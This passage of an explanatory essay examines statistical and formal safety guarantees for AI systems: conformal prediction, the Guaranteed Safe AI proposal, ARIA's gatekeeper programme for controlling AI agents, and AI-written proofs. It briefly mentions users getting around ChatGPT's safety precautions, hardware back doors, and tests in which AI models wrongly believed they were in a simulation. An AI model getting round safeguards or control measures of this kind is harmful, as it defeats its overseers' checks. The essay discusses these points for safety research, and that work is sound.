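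A group-wise guarantee requires P(failure | group g) ≤ δ for every group g. To provide this with conformal prediction, a designer must choose the groups in advance, collect past cases from each, and make sure the system can tell which group a person belongs to. For a 95% success rate, each group needs at least 19 cases. With fewer, the system can meet the guarantee only by including every possible answer in its prediction set, so KnowNo would always ask for help.

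Nineteen cases are enough only on average over the sets of cases a designer might collect. About one set in twenty would leave the group with a true success rate below 85%. The total number of cases needed also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, which need at least 19,456 cases. If groups overlap, the system can use the most cautious threshold of any group the person belongs to, but it will then ask more questions or keep wider margins. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average within each group, and someone like Kate may be unusual in every group she belongs to.

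### New users and people who adapt

Conformal prediction assumes that past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. New users can break this assumption. If the badly served users grow from a tenth of all users to half, the robot's overall failure rate rises from 5% to 21%, even though it behaves the same way towards each person. A group-wise guarantee still holds when the proportions of the groups change, but it doesn't cover a group that was missing from the data.

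People may also change because of the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them. A safety record from before that change would no longer apply. Pedestrians who learn that a robot always gives way may start to walk closer to it. If its designers then adjust its margins, pedestrians may adapt again.

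Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a million miles without the test driver intervening would show that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This overstates the evidence, even if nobody adapts. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure, and 95% confidence would require about three million miles without one.

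A system can keep recalibrating as it works. In one version with a target failure rate of 5%, each failure widens the system's margin 19 times as much as each success narrows it. In the long run the failure rate approaches 5%, even if people change. But this is only an average over time, so the robot may fail often in the weeks after a change. Gonzales and colleagues criticise a related method for the same reason and prefer a guarantee for each step, but theirs relies more on the future resembling the past.

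Caution can also prevent the learning that a guarantee relies on. Ganguly and Křetínský prove that their system becomes less cautious as it identifies its environment, provided it keeps encountering situations that distinguish the types of environment. In their bridge example, crawling has the same result in both types, so only sprinting could distinguish them. A system that crawls until it is 98.3% sure would learn nothing from its crossings, and without evidence from elsewhere it would crawl every time.

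### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods, called Guaranteed Safe AI, that would make the assumptions behind a safety claim explicit. It has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

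For a self-driving car, the specification could be a rulebook like the one in the fourth view. The world model would describe the vehicle, the weather, other road users and people's preferences. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core rules.

The case for this approach is that testing can miss dangerous behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade with a better theoretical understanding.

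Whoever writes the specification has to decide whose tolerance for risk counts. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to express society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. If the specification relies on a reward function learned from people's behaviour and that function is wrong, the verifier may correctly prove that the car does something its passengers do not want.

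People are also hard to represent in a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of actions a person might take and proving safety for all of them, instead of predicting which one they will take. RSS does this when it assumes a maximum braking rate. A larger set makes the proof more trustworthy but the system more cautious.

### The critics' case

Critics object that a proof applies only to a mathematical description, and that nobody can describe most serious dangers accurately enough. NASA engineers used formal tools to verify a computer design for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. They showed that the design had no errors for any permitted input, but not that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail.

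Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Blocking a fixed list of known sequences is feasible, but proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of how it affects the human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". AI may shorten that time, but the model would have to exist before anyone could rely on the proof.

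Critics also ask how anyone would know that a proof describes the system they are using. A chip may contain a defect or a hidden back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot check which version the company is running.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

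$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Compounding the failure probability ε over every decision avoids overstating safety, but the resulting guarantee can be very weak. If ε is one in 10,000 and a robot makes ten decisions a second, the lower bound on its probability of remaining safe falls to 2.7% after an hour.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a dangerous system needs to predict only the effects its plan depends on, while a proof of safety has to cover every harmful side effect. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a written model at least lets other people inspect those beliefs. But testing on real roads can reveal effects that nobody thought to put in a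 model.

The two sides are closest on narrow properties, such as nobody being able to log into a computer without the right credentials. They disagree more about policy. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for medicines. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it is no substitute for other work on AI safety.

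The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the best-known funded programme, which has moved towards software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the £59 million programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part.

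ARIA has since dropped its original plan for that part and expanded its work on the mathematical tools. It says its core mission is the same, but it has shifted the focus of its applications towards cybersecurity and expects the first ones to be there and in microelectronics. These fields mostly require modelling code or circuits, so the critics' objections are much weaker there than for traffic or medicine.

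### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, verifying even simple software took a lot of expert work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of it. AI now does this on a large scale. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported in September that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had put its results into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

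Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check such a proof, so people can rely on the checker without understanding the argument. They still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Mathematicians agree on how to state the Navier–Stokes problem, but there is no comparable agreement on what it means for a car to drive safely.

Proofs about software are an intermediate case between proofs in mathematics and proofs about traffic. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

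These proofs cover the compiled code that a processor runs. Amazon Web Services uses a less direct method for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the company proves properties of a model of Cedar, then tests whether the production code behaves like the model. Proofs about compiled code don't depend on such tests, but they still assume that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips.

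Proofs that take less work make a shield or a safety filter easier to verify, and to re-verify after each update. They do not establish whether the road is wet or a passenger is in a hurry. A world model can be wrong about something very basic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which AI models had been told they were in a simulation but actually had access to the internet.

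AI may also help people write better specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose and criticise them, and to find cases where two candidates differ. For example, one rule might require a car to leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of space, while another limits the cyclist's risk. On a narrow street, the first could keep the car behind the cyclist for a kilometre, while the second might let it pass slowly, leaving a metre of space. A city could look at a few dozen such cases before deciding which rule it wants carmakers to prove their cars follow.
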